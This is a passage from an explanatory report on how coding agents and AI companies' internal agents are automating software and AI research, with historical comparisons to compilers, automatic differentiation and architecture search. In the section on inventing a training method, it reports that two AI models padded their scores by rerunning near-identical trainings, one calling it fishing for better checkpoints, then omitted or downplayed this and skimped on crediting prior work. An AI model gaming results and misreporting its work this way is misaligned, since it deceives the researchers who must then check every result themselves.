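By then such a trial had also become hard to run, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI would have saved the most time. METR concluded that its data understated the benefit and that it would have to redesign the experiment.

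So the slowdown measured in 2025 is out of date, but these trials have not produced a reliable figure to replace it. Bessen cites case studies that found gains of 30%, 50% or more. The increase in GitHub releases is at the lower end of that range. Agents have improved since METR's second trial, so its estimates may already be too low. Even a 50% gain would be far less than the tenfold gains claimed for earlier programming tools.

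Checking agents' code takes up some of the time that agents save. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Simon Willison, a well-known developer who is mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning from supervising agents. They also describe SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions that open-source developers chose to share. Only 44% of the code that agents wrote in those sessions made it into the developers' saved changes. When developers left the coding to an agent, the changes introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of human-only work. Developers who share their sessions may not be typical, but both figures suggest that somebody still has to be able to recognise bad code.

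### If companies stop training juniors

People usually learn to recognise bad code by writing some and having a more experienced colleague correct it, but fewer people now get that chance. One of the sharpest changes has been in South Korea, where companies used to recruit new software engineers in annual groups. According to *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), leading technology companies there have stopped open recruitment of juniors. Postings for information technology jobs fell by 43% between 2023 and 2024, and only 4.4% of them were for entry-level positions.

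A software engineer who blogs at emptysqua.re calls this a tragedy of the commons, in which each company does what suits it and all of them end up worse off. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose training a junior costs a company $100,000 and makes the junior worth an extra $160,000 to whoever employs them. Training is worthwhile for the industry. But if half of all juniors leave once trained, the company can expect to get back only $80,000, so it is better off hiring experienced people from its competitors. Juniors used to do useful routine work while they trained, which helped cover the cost. If an agent does that work for less, fewer companies will train anyone.

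The evidence that this is already reducing skill is thin. *Engineering Trustworthy, Large-Scale Software Systems with AI* (Mackoul, 2026) reports that a workshop of computer scientists in February 2026 concluded that AI tools can make experts more capable while leaving less experienced developers less skilled and dependent on the tools. That is expert opinion, and the summary gives no measurements. Narayanan said in his keynote that he tries to master a task before using AI for it, because otherwise he loses what little skill he has. The payroll data show only that employment of older workers has grown faster in occupations that depend on experience, which suggests that employers still want experienced people.

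A shortage would also take years to appear. Suppose engineers need eight years to become good judges of other people's code and then work for another 32. Each year, about one in 32 experienced engineers retires, and a newly experienced one replaces them. If companies have hired 20% fewer juniors each year since 2023 than they did before, the number of experienced engineers doesn't change until 2031. It then falls by about 0.6% a year, and by 2041 it is 6% lower than it would have been.

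That is a small loss if the amount of code to check stays the same, but agents are producing more of it. The calculation also assumes that the missing juniors never enter the profession, though some may enter later. If companies run short in 2031, any juniors they hire then will need until 2039 to gain the same experience.

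## Software tools that automated parts of AI research before 2022

AI researchers automated parts of their work long before coding agents existed. In the 2010s, software took over the calculus needed to train a neural network, and other programs began to choose a network's settings and structure.

### Calculus by hand

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters a little at a time to reduce the network's error. To do this, researchers need to know how much the error would change if each parameter rose slightly. These rates of change are derivatives, and together they make up the gradient.

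A very small example has two parameters, w and b. The network takes an input x and predicts wx + b. Its error is the squared difference between the prediction and the correct answer, y:

E = (wx + b − y)²

Suppose x = 3, y = 10, w = 2 and b = 1. The prediction is 7, which is 3 too low, so the error is 9. A researcher working by hand would use the rules of calculus to derive two formulas:

- ∂E/∂w = 2x(wx + b − y) = 2 × 3 × (−3) = −18
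- ∂E/∂b = 2(wx + b − y) = 2 × (−3) = −6

Both derivatives are negative, so raising either parameter reduces the error, and w has three times as much effect as b. Training then moves each parameter in the direction that reduces the error, by a small multiple of its derivative. If the multiple is 0.01, w rises to 2.18 and b to 1.06. The prediction becomes 7.6 and the error falls to 5.76. Training then repeats the process with the new values.

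Real networks chain many more steps together. Researchers had to derive a formula for each kind of parameter, write code for it, and redo the work whenever they changed the design. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) describes this as slow and prone to error. A program with a wrong sign in a formula might still run, but the network could learn badly, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the idea was at fault.

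Researchers could avoid the algebra by changing a parameter slightly and measuring how the error changed. For example, raising w from 2 to 2.01 reduces the error from 9 to 8.8209, a rate of −17.91, close to the exact −18. But this method needs a separate run of the network for every parameter, so one small adjustment to a network with a million parameters would take a million runs. It is useful for checking a few formulas but far too slow for training.

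### From derivation to one command

Automatic differentiation gives exact derivatives without anyone deriving a formula for the whole network. The software records each simple operation as the network runs, then works backwards through the record. For the two-parameter example, the record looks like this:

| Operation | Result | Change in the error per unit change in this result |
|---|---|---|
| p = w × x | 6 | −6 |
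| q = p + b | 7 | −6 |
| d = q − y | −3 | 2 × (−3) = −6 |
| E = d² | 9 | 1 |

The software fills in the last column from the bottom up, using a stored rule for each operation. Squaring d contributes a factor of 2d, while adding or subtracting leaves the derivative unchanged. The derivative for b is −6, and the derivative for w is −6 × 3 = −18 because p is w times 3. Both match the results calculated by hand.

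One backward pass gives the derivatives for every parameter at once. According to Baydin and colleagues, it typically takes two or three times as many operations as running the calculation itself, however many parameters there are. In PyTorch, one of the most popular tools of this kind, the user writes two lines:

`error = (w*x + b - y)**2`

`error.backward()`

PyTorch's *A Gentle Introduction to torch.autograd* (2017) works through a two-parameter example and confirms that the `backward()` command gives the same gradients as the hand-derived formulas. If a researcher adds ten layers to a network, the call to `backward()` stays the same.

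The idea of automatic differentiation is nearly as old as programming. In 1952, Hopper described a compiler that would work out derivatives, and Baydin and colleagues date the first truly automatic version of the backward method to 1980. Neural network researchers reinvented the method several times and called it backpropagation. Yet Baydin and Pearlmutter wrote in *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning* (2014) that people in machine learning still made little use of the available general-purpose tools.

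Three packages did most to reduce the need to derive gradients by hand. The first was Theano, from the University of Montreal. In *Theano*, Bastien, Lamblin and colleagues (2012) emphasised that users could change a model's equations without having to work out the new gradients themselves, which also removed a source of mistakes.

Google's TensorFlow followed. In the company's previous system, trying a new rule for adjusting parameters sometimes required rewriting internal C++ code. Abadi, Barham and colleagues (2016) report in *TensorFlow* that most users could not do this. The new system let them build such rules from basic operations, and they soon built several.

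PyTorch, developed largely at Facebook, let researchers write a neural network as an ordinary Python program and inspect it with ordinary debugging tools. In *PyTorch* (2019), Paszke, Lerer and colleagues counted 296 papers that mentioned the tool among that year's submissions to a single AI conference.

### Programs that design networks

Besides doing the calculus, researchers had to choose hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training starts, such as the number of layers or the 0.01 in the example above. A program can do this by trying every combination on a grid or by picking combinations at random, which often works better. Suppose there are two settings and enough computing power for nine runs. A grid tries three values of each setting. If only one setting matters, the grid has tested three values of it, while nine random picks would have tested nine. *Bilevel Optimization for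 Neural Architecture Search* (2026) gives this as the reason random search often matches or beats more structured methods that use the same computing power.

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, covers every step from cleaning the data to choosing a network's architecture, which is its pattern of layers and connections. Automating the choice of architecture is called neural architecture search. It dates from the late 1980s, but it attracted little attention until two Google researchers published a striking result, according to *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023).

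*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) describes a system that used one neural network, the controller, to design others. The controller proposed a design as a list of choices. The system built that network, trained it and measured its accuracy on images it had not trained on. It then adjusted the controller to make designs like the accurate ones more likely, and repeated the cycle.

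In the basic version, the controller chose the number of filters in each layer and their height and width. A filter is a small pattern detector that the network slides across an image. The controller had four options for each of these three settings, which gave 64 combinations per layer and more than 10²⁷ possible designs for a 15-layer network, not counting different ways to connect the layers.

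Zoph and Le tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They used 800 graphics processors (GPUs) to train 800 networks at a time, and tried 12,800 in total. Their best network had an error rate of 3.65%, compared with 3.74% for a human-designed network of a similar type. The best human design, which used a technique that Zoph and Le's did not, reached 3.46%.

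Zoph and Le themselves deserve some of the credit for the 3.65% error rate. The search found a network with an error rate of 4.47%, and they reduced it to 3.65% by adding 40 filters to every layer. They had also decided which options the controller could choose from.

### How close random search came

Later researchers tested how much the search algorithms improved on random choice. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) picked designs at random, kept the best, and compared the result with DARTS, a leading search method. On CIFAR-10, random search had an average error rate of 2.85%, against 2.76% for DARTS. On a language task, random search did slightly better than DARTS in one run and worse in another.

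Li and Talwalkar did not test Zoph and Le's original search, which would have been extremely expensive to repeat. Zoph and Le had themselves found that the controller beat random search on a language task. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017) reports a similar advantage on CIFAR-10, of more than one percentage point, though it measured accuracy after only brief training. The early searches may therefore have beaten random search by a wider margin than the later ones did.

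Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, explain why the gap was so small. They compared eight search methods with the average of a few randomly drawn networks. On CIFAR-10, the most successful method improved on that average by only 0.69 percentage points, and one method did worse. They then trained 214 networks drawn at random from a popular set of design options, and accuracy ranged only from 96.18% to 97.56%. People had chosen the options so well that it was hard to pick a bad network. Changing the training procedure, which people had also designed, changed accuracy by more than three points.

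According to White and colleagues, architecture searches have beaten the best human designs on many tasks. But each search chose among options that usually came from successful human designs, so it mostly refined ideas that people had already had. Human researchers developed the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in 2017, when architecture search was already fashionable.

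Agents based on language models can read papers, suggest ideas that nobody listed in advance, and write the code to test them, but *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of such systems, finds them much weaker at validating results and abandoning bad ideas. The older approach of searching a fixed list of options is also still used, and Narayanan describes some of what is now called self-improvement as elaborate parameter search.

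### Growth in the field

Automating the design of neural networks created a good deal of work for researchers. White and colleagues count over 1,000 papers in about two years on architecture search, which few people had worked on before 2017. The count doesn't measure how many people worked on the subject, but researchers had to write each paper.

AI research as a whole also grew quickly in the 2010s, and the new tools may be only part of the reason. Eric Drexler, a writer on technology, argues in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* that Theano and its successors opened neural networks, once a specialised practice, to many more people. He adds that large datasets and GPUs were needed too.

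It is hard to say how much the tools contributed, because the field's success had other causes too. Abadi and colleagues credit better models and larger datasets as well as software, and Paszke and colleagues add cheap GPUs and free Python packages. Hardware alone made a large difference. In 2012, one leading result in image recognition took three days on 16,000 processor cores, while another took six days on two GPUs, which a university group could afford.

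The timing also fits poorly with the idea that these tools caused deep learning's growth. Automatic differentiation had been available since 1980 without setting off a boom, and deep learning was already taking off in 2014, when Baydin and Pearlmutter found general-purpose tools in little use. The field's growth was also partly a cause of the tools. Paszke and colleagues write that growing interest in deep learning led to an "explosion of machine learning tools".

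Separating these effects would require comparing similar groups of researchers who got the tools at different times, which Drexler does not attempt. The tools very probably let more people do AI research, because most of Google's own researchers could not make certain changes without them. It is unknown how many people entered the field as a result.

### The nearest precedent

Of the cases discussed so far, automating the derivation of gradients is the closest to automating AI research, because the work was part of AI research. Most of the people who derived gradients also chose what to study, so unlike the human computers, they still had plenty of other work once that task was automated.

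Researchers also moved on to problems the tools did not cover. Once TensorFlow handled the gradients, its users experimented with new training rules. Architecture search was supposed to remove the need for expert designers, but the experts turned to designing the training procedures and the lists of options the search chose from. Yang and colleagues ask why people put so much effort into building expert knowledge into the process if the aim is to find good networks without human intervention.

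Researchers could always move to other work when these tools automated part of their job, because none of the tools chose which problem to solve. Automatic differentiation computes the exact gradient of whatever error formula it is given, even if that formula measures the wrong thing. Zoph and Le chose accuracy on CIFAR-10 as the objective for their architecture-search controller. An agent that also chose the research questions would take over the work that researchers moved into when earlier tools automated their other tasks.

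These tools also could not judge what a result meant. A search could measure its network's accuracy at 97%, but it could not show that a random network would have done almost as well. People had to discover that, which took more than two years from Zoph and Le's paper to Li and Talwalkar's. Li and Talwalkar examined 12 papers that had presented new search methods at leading conferences since 2018 and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

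## AI companies automating their own research

With automatic differentiation and architecture search, researchers still chose what to study and decided what the results meant. The agents AI companies now use in their own research do far more of the work, including a little of this choosing and interpreting. Most of the evidence comes from the companies, which sell the systems they are measuring, though outsiders have recently run their own tests.

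### How much of the code AI writes

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share had been a few per cent before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a figure of 90% or more, but that figure also includes scripts and experimental code.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

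These two figures alone don't show that people write less code than they used to. They would also fit an engineer who types as much as ever while an agent works alongside. Suppose an engineer's output rose from 100 lines a day to 800, and Claude wrote 80% of the 800. The other 160 lines would be more than the engineer produced before. If Claude's share were 90%, only 80 lines would be left. People probably do type much less, because some of the remainder is automatically generated code or Claude's work that the company's tracking missed. One employee told colleagues that it had been about five months since they last wrote any code.

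Many Anthropic staff think Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 but is now about as good. *My picture of the present in AI* is less positive. It says that AI-written code is generally sloppier and less reliable, and that it has become more common for nobody, including the AI, to understand a piece of code well. It adds that much AI research can tolerate this because people usually run experiments in fairly small, self-contained projects.

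Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has examined what the eightfold rise implies about the rest of an engineer's job. If engineers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as planning and reading results, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of this other work, then by Brooks's formula they could at most double their output of code. An eightfold rise would be impossible under these assumptions, so either agents have sped up the other work too, or much of the new code gets less thought than the old code. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his modelling.

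### Output, speed and value

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with its Claude Mythos Preview model as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of project they would have been doing anyway. The company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. In a May 2026 review, METR had already concluded that the results of an earlier Anthropic staff survey were weak evidence about risk, because of problems including the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions.

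Even an accurate answer depends on what the question means by "output". Another METR publication from May 2026 reports a survey in which the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast, but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The gap makes sense if people do the most valuable things first. A researcher who used to build one analysis tool a week, worth 10 points on some scale, might now build three, worth 10, 4 and 1, and so work three times as fast but produce 1.5 times the value.

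Making researchers faster also speeds up AI progress, but by a smaller factor, because their experiments still need computing power. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a staff productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that this estimate is far too high and guesses that researchers working five times as fast would be enough. If so, a true fourfold gain in March would have brought Anthropic most of the way to doubling its pace, which the post takes as a reason to doubt the fourfold gain.

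### When Claude chose the next step

Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement. It took sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In each session it picked a moment when the researcher took an unhelpful direction and later corrected it. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and suggested what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

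Across these 129 moments, Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

This does not show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately selected moments when they had chosen badly. It ran the same test on another 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and there the models won only about 20% of the time. So the overall result depends on how often researchers go wrong. If the model wins 64% of the time after a bad choice and 20% after a good one, it comes out ahead overall only if more than about two thirds of the researchers' choices are bad:

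0.68 × 64% + 0.32 × 20% ≈ 50%

The 129 cases are better suited to comparing Anthropic's models with one another, which is mainly how Anthropic uses them. The 13-point rise in five months looks like real improvement, but with so few cases, a good part of it could be due to chance.

### The 97% result

Claude does best when somebody else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to make the same program, which trains a small AI model, run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against expecting similar speedups in real training because the starting program leaves a lot of room for improvement.

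In another project, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, which is whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Progress was measured by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own score and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of this gap after about a week of work, while the agents closed 97%.

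The agents came up with the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. They worked for a total of 800 hours, about ten times as many hours as two people work in a week. The computing cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour, and it would be hard to hire a researcher at that rate.

However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. People also chose the objective in Zoph and Le's architecture search, but they gave that system a list of options to pick from, which these agents did not have. The project is good evidence that agents can do the middle stages of research on a problem with a clear score, but weaker evidence that they can produce results a company would want to use.

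### OpenAI's "research intern" and Anthropic's 26%

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company refers to its own measurements but doesn't specify a pass mark.

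The agents often need direction even on shorter tasks. OpenAI reports that over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken and whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an unclear outcome. These interventions are consistent with the announcement, since the definition of an intern includes human direction, but they mean that a researcher often can't leave an agent to do a day's work unattended.

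Before June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people there worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Hours are a poor measure of work, though, because an agent can write a program in minutes or run all night on a bad idea.

Later in September, Anthropic announced that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development. The figure comes from the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, by Favaro and Wright. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that it rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. They describe it as the share of R&D work that AI completed autonomously, with only high-level human supervision.

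That description slightly overstates how fully Claude automates the 26%. According to *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, Anthropic says Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" under human supervision. A person may therefore still do part of the task. Somebody also had to write the prompt, which usually means deciding that the task was worth doing. Even so, a rise from 1% to 26% in five months is very fast, and Claude also helps with much of the other 74%.

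### Google DeepMind reports no speed-up

Google DeepMind gave a more cautious account in October 2026. According to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...", AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work. DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, because its internal index of capabilities had kept rising steadily. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

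In late November, by contrast, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, in an interview reported in The News International's "Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases". He seems to have used the term in its loose sense, in which AI helps to build its successors but people can still be involved. If so, his claim need not contradict the 88%. It is harder to reconcile with the finding of no significant speed-up, unless a great deal changed in a few weeks, and a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measurement.

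The three companies' figures look comparable but measure different things:

| Company | What it measured | Result | Period (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lines of merged code that Claude wrote | More than 80% | May |
| Anthropic | Model R&D that Claude leads | 26% | August |
| OpenAI | Days of agent running time per human workday | 3.1 | Mid-August |
| OpenAI | Successful 4–8 hour tasks in which people intervened | Over half | Six months before September |
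| Google DeepMind | Code changes that needed a person to steer or contribute | About 88% | October |

The 12% left after subtracting DeepMind's 88% from 100% is not comparable to Anthropic's 26%, because most code changes are small and a company could automate thousands of them without handing over a single research project. Anthropic's 80% is consistent with DeepMind's 88%, since an agent can write all the code for a change that a person is steering.

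### What METR found inside Anthropic

Anthropic let a small METR team study its internal data for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. The team examined the company's benchmark results, computing power, staffing and use of AI, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* appeared in November. Anthropic was entitled to redact non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it did this to avoid helping other developers.

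METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Scores on Anthropic's own version of a standard capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, possibly because the index had understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models.

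Scripps News (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's conclusion is narrower because it covers only well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far this conclusion applies to messier work.

A company can also speed up by hiring more people or buying more computers. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace went from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would have been about 1.2. METR thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

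In a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. But METR thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated R&D.

Anthropic's and DeepMind's results conflict less than they appear to. The companies have different models and ways of working, and DeepMind's steady trend would be hard to distinguish from a 1.1-times acceleration, the bottom of METR's range. Both results also show that AI can write most of a company's code while progress speeds up by a factor of two or less.

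### Inventing a training method

None of this tests whether agents can do a whole research project on their own. Owen and Bye of the research group Epoch AI tried to test that by asking models to match a training method that people had invented.

The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes. Owen and Bye asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing one. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each could use 3,000 hours of GPU time, or about 16 days on eight GPUs.

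On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training considerably slower, so Owen and Bye also compared the methods after similar amounts of time. Counting only improvements within the rules, they found that Sol's method then achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, and even this seems to have come from copying methods that Sol had already learned. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

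Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs. Results vary a little from one run to the next, so the best of many runs will look good even if the method does nothing. If a useless method scores 50 on average and its results typically vary by 1 point, the best of ten runs will average about 51.5. A careful researcher would report the average, or at least mention the other nine runs.

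This was not a simple oversight, because both models wrote in their transcripts that the reruns would falsely inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both models also described the new techniques at length, although these did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work the techniques came from. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. They had to check every result themselves, which is much more work than reading a report.

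Newer models, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, came out while Owen and Bye were finishing the study. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a method based on a partial version of SDPO that it did not credit. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original result. These models had trouble both finding a good idea and implementing one, which fits poorly with the view that AI is excellent at engineering and lacks only research taste.

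In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that people had already worked on but not published, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

The contrast with Anthropic's 97% partly reflects what the agents had to beat. In the safety project, they had to beat two people who had worked on the problem for a week. Owen and Bye compared the agents with a published method that people had chosen because it worked. Many human researchers who set out to invent a better training method would fail too, and nobody measured how many. Two questions and one training method are also a small sample. Owen and Bye think last year's models would have done far worse. The tests do show that agents can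 succeed at the engineering without producing a good research result.

### What the researchers do now

At the start of 2026, the typical researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median user relied on them every day, often with several sessions open at once, and used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 worth a day. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

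People there now spend less time asking one another for help. Attendance has fallen at the office hours that several teams set up for researchers whose experiments weren't working, and one team has stopped holding them to concentrate on other improvements to its systems. People also ask fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels. An Anthropic employee regretted a similar change, writing that asking a colleague to help get a script running used to create "a little debt, a little mutual awareness", which asking Claude does not.

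The people who held OpenAI's office hours lost that task but kept their jobs. They still had other work to do on the systems, much as researchers did when they no longer had to derive gradients.

People at OpenAI still make the main decisions, including whether to scale up, pause or release a system. When the company sorted its agents' output by type of work, writing research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January. By August all categories had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny share.

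OpenAI measured this in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and planning takes few of them. A researcher might ask an agent which of five experiments to run and get a two-line answer, followed by 2,000 lines of code. The answer would add very little to the token count even if it settled the direction of the project. Counting hours has the same problem, as Owen's interviews showed.

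*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025) found that AI was radically changing the work of the company's engineers and researchers, who felt both hope and concern. It drew on a survey of 132 of them and 53 interviews, all from August 2025. Since then, they have spent more of the day directing agents and reviewing their output, and reviewing has become a bottleneck. One employee said that people now have the ideas and models implement and test them about ten times as fast.

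### Is the number of researchers rising or falling?

There is no good public figure for how many engineers or researchers Anthropic and OpenAI employ. Anthropic's June report and OpenAI's September report give many figures per engineer or per researcher, but neither gives a headcount. METR reviewed Anthropic's headcount, but the published findings concern the pace of progress. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include senior people from both companies, write only that the leading developers employ "thousands of researchers".

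Figures per person can't fill the gap, because a company could truthfully report the same gain whether its research staff was growing or shrinking.

There is some evidence that these companies want to do more research than they can. Anthropic says its staff now come up with far more ideas and projects than it can pursue. This would be a reason to hire if the company lacked people. But OpenAI says computing power also limits progress and expects it may matter more as other bottlenecks ease, and a company with no spare computing power gains little by hiring people to think of more experiments.

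Spending on agents is also comparable to salaries. At $600 a day, a researcher who works 250 days a year uses $150,000 worth of AI, and one of the heaviest users, at $7,000 a day, uses $1.75 million worth. Running the models costs OpenAI less than its customers pay, but it could use those computers for other work. For now it is paying for both the agents and the people who direct them. This is to be expected while over half of the successful day-long tasks still need someone to step in, but it is little evidence of what the company would do if they didn't.

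## Why some automated work loses its workers and other work gains them

The world does far more arithmetic than it did in 1940, but hardly anyone earns a living doing it by hand. ENIAC could do a day's work for one of de Prony's human computers in about a fifth of a second, and people soon wanted even faster machines. The job of human computer therefore disappeared even though demand for arithmetic was growing. Demand for software also soared, but the number of programmers grew with it, even as compilers and other tools took over much of their work.

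### The cases side by side

| Case | What machines took over | What remained for people | Demand | Time it took | Who got the new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human computers | Calculating by fixed rules | Choosing problems and planning calculations, mostly other people's jobs | Soared | About 30 years from the 1940s | Machines did the extra calculating; people did the programming, often newcomers |
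| Compilers | Writing machine instructions | Deciding what a program should do, writing it and debugging it | Soared, helped by cheaper computers | About 18 months for FORTRAN to overtake hand coding on the IBM 704 | People |
| Fourth-generation languages and spreadsheets | Reports, database queries and simple calculations | More complicated software | Grew strongly | About 20 years | People, including office workers who were not programmers |
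| Automatic differentiation and architecture search | Deriving gradients, choosing settings and designs | Choosing problems, setting the options and judging results | Grew quickly, for several reasons | Over 30 years from the first tool to common use | People |
| Coding agents | Much of the coding and debugging | Deciding what to build and answering for the result | Growing, but with fewer jobs for young developers | Under way | Mostly people so far |
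| AI companies' own research | Most of the code and a growing share of whole tasks | Priorities, direction and review | More ideas than the companies can pursue | Under way | People and AI systems |

Demand rose in every case, so it can't explain why only the human computers disappeared. The cases differed in whether the additional work needed people. Those who only calculated did one task with fixed rules, and once a machine could do it, the same machine could do it for any number of tables. By the employment identity, more demand creates no jobs once each unit takes no human time. Programming tools, however, always left some work for people to do on every new program, such as deciding which staff a payroll total should include.

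The human computers' own careers fit this explanation, because those who became programmers or engineers had usually done more than calculate. But they were also better educated, which would have helped them whatever their old jobs had involved. Only one of these occupations disappeared, so the table can only suggest an explanation.

### Which case AI research resembles

AI research currently looks more like programming, because people still choose priorities, correct the agents and judge the results. But as with programmers and software developers, some people have much less of this work than others.

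In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI research is mostly like building with Lego rather than discovering general relativity. Ideas as important as the Transformer come along only occasionally. Most of the time, researchers make a working system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and make the system bigger again. If Clark is right, an AI system with no great ideas of its own could still do most of what moves the field forward, though more slowly than one that had them.

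Some readers of Clark's newsletter, Import AI, disagreed. One, who has done AI research, replied that there are far too many possible experiments to search through without creativity. This reader expected AI to automate much of what junior research scientists do now, and expected researchers' tasks to shift, just as junior software engineers can move on to designing systems. Such a shift may help people who already have a job, but the fall in hiring of young developers suggests that it does less for those looking for their first one.

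AI research may not keep resembling programming. Compilers still translate programs, as they did in 1957, but AI companies are trying to automate choosing what to work on and judging the results, as well as coding. If they succeed, AI research will resemble programming for only a few years before it loses its workers, as hand calculation did.

### Four models of automated research

People at CSET's workshop kept talking past one another because they had different ideas of how automation would proceed. Toner and colleagues describe four of these ideas.

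In the productivity-multiplier model, AI takes over a growing share of research and speeds up the whole process, perhaps making it 20% faster at first, then 10, 100 and 1,000 times faster. Tasks that are hard to automate cause only short delays, because faster research soon makes it possible to automate them too. AI capabilities then grow explosively. The need for human researchers falls towards zero, though companies might keep some for legal or other reasons.

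The same process can also fail to keep progress accelerating, if AI does more and more of the research but the results improve AI too little. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* gives some figures for how much the outcome could vary. Each year, an AI company learns to get roughly four times as much out of the same computing power. With ten times as many researchers, most of them automated, the yearly gain might be 40 times, though this is unlikely according to the essay. If people were already finding most of the available improvements, the gain might be only 8 times, or even 4.8.

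Researchers could lose their jobs even if AI stopped improving before it could do everything they do. Some would stay, but AI would already be doing much of the work, and a company that gained little from more research would have less reason to pay for it.

The third model uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about what happens when only part of a process gets faster. If p is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes, the whole process becomes

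1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the result approaches 1 / (1 − p), the same ceiling as in Brooks's argument about programming languages.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Upper limit, however fast AI becomes |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.43 times | 1.5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

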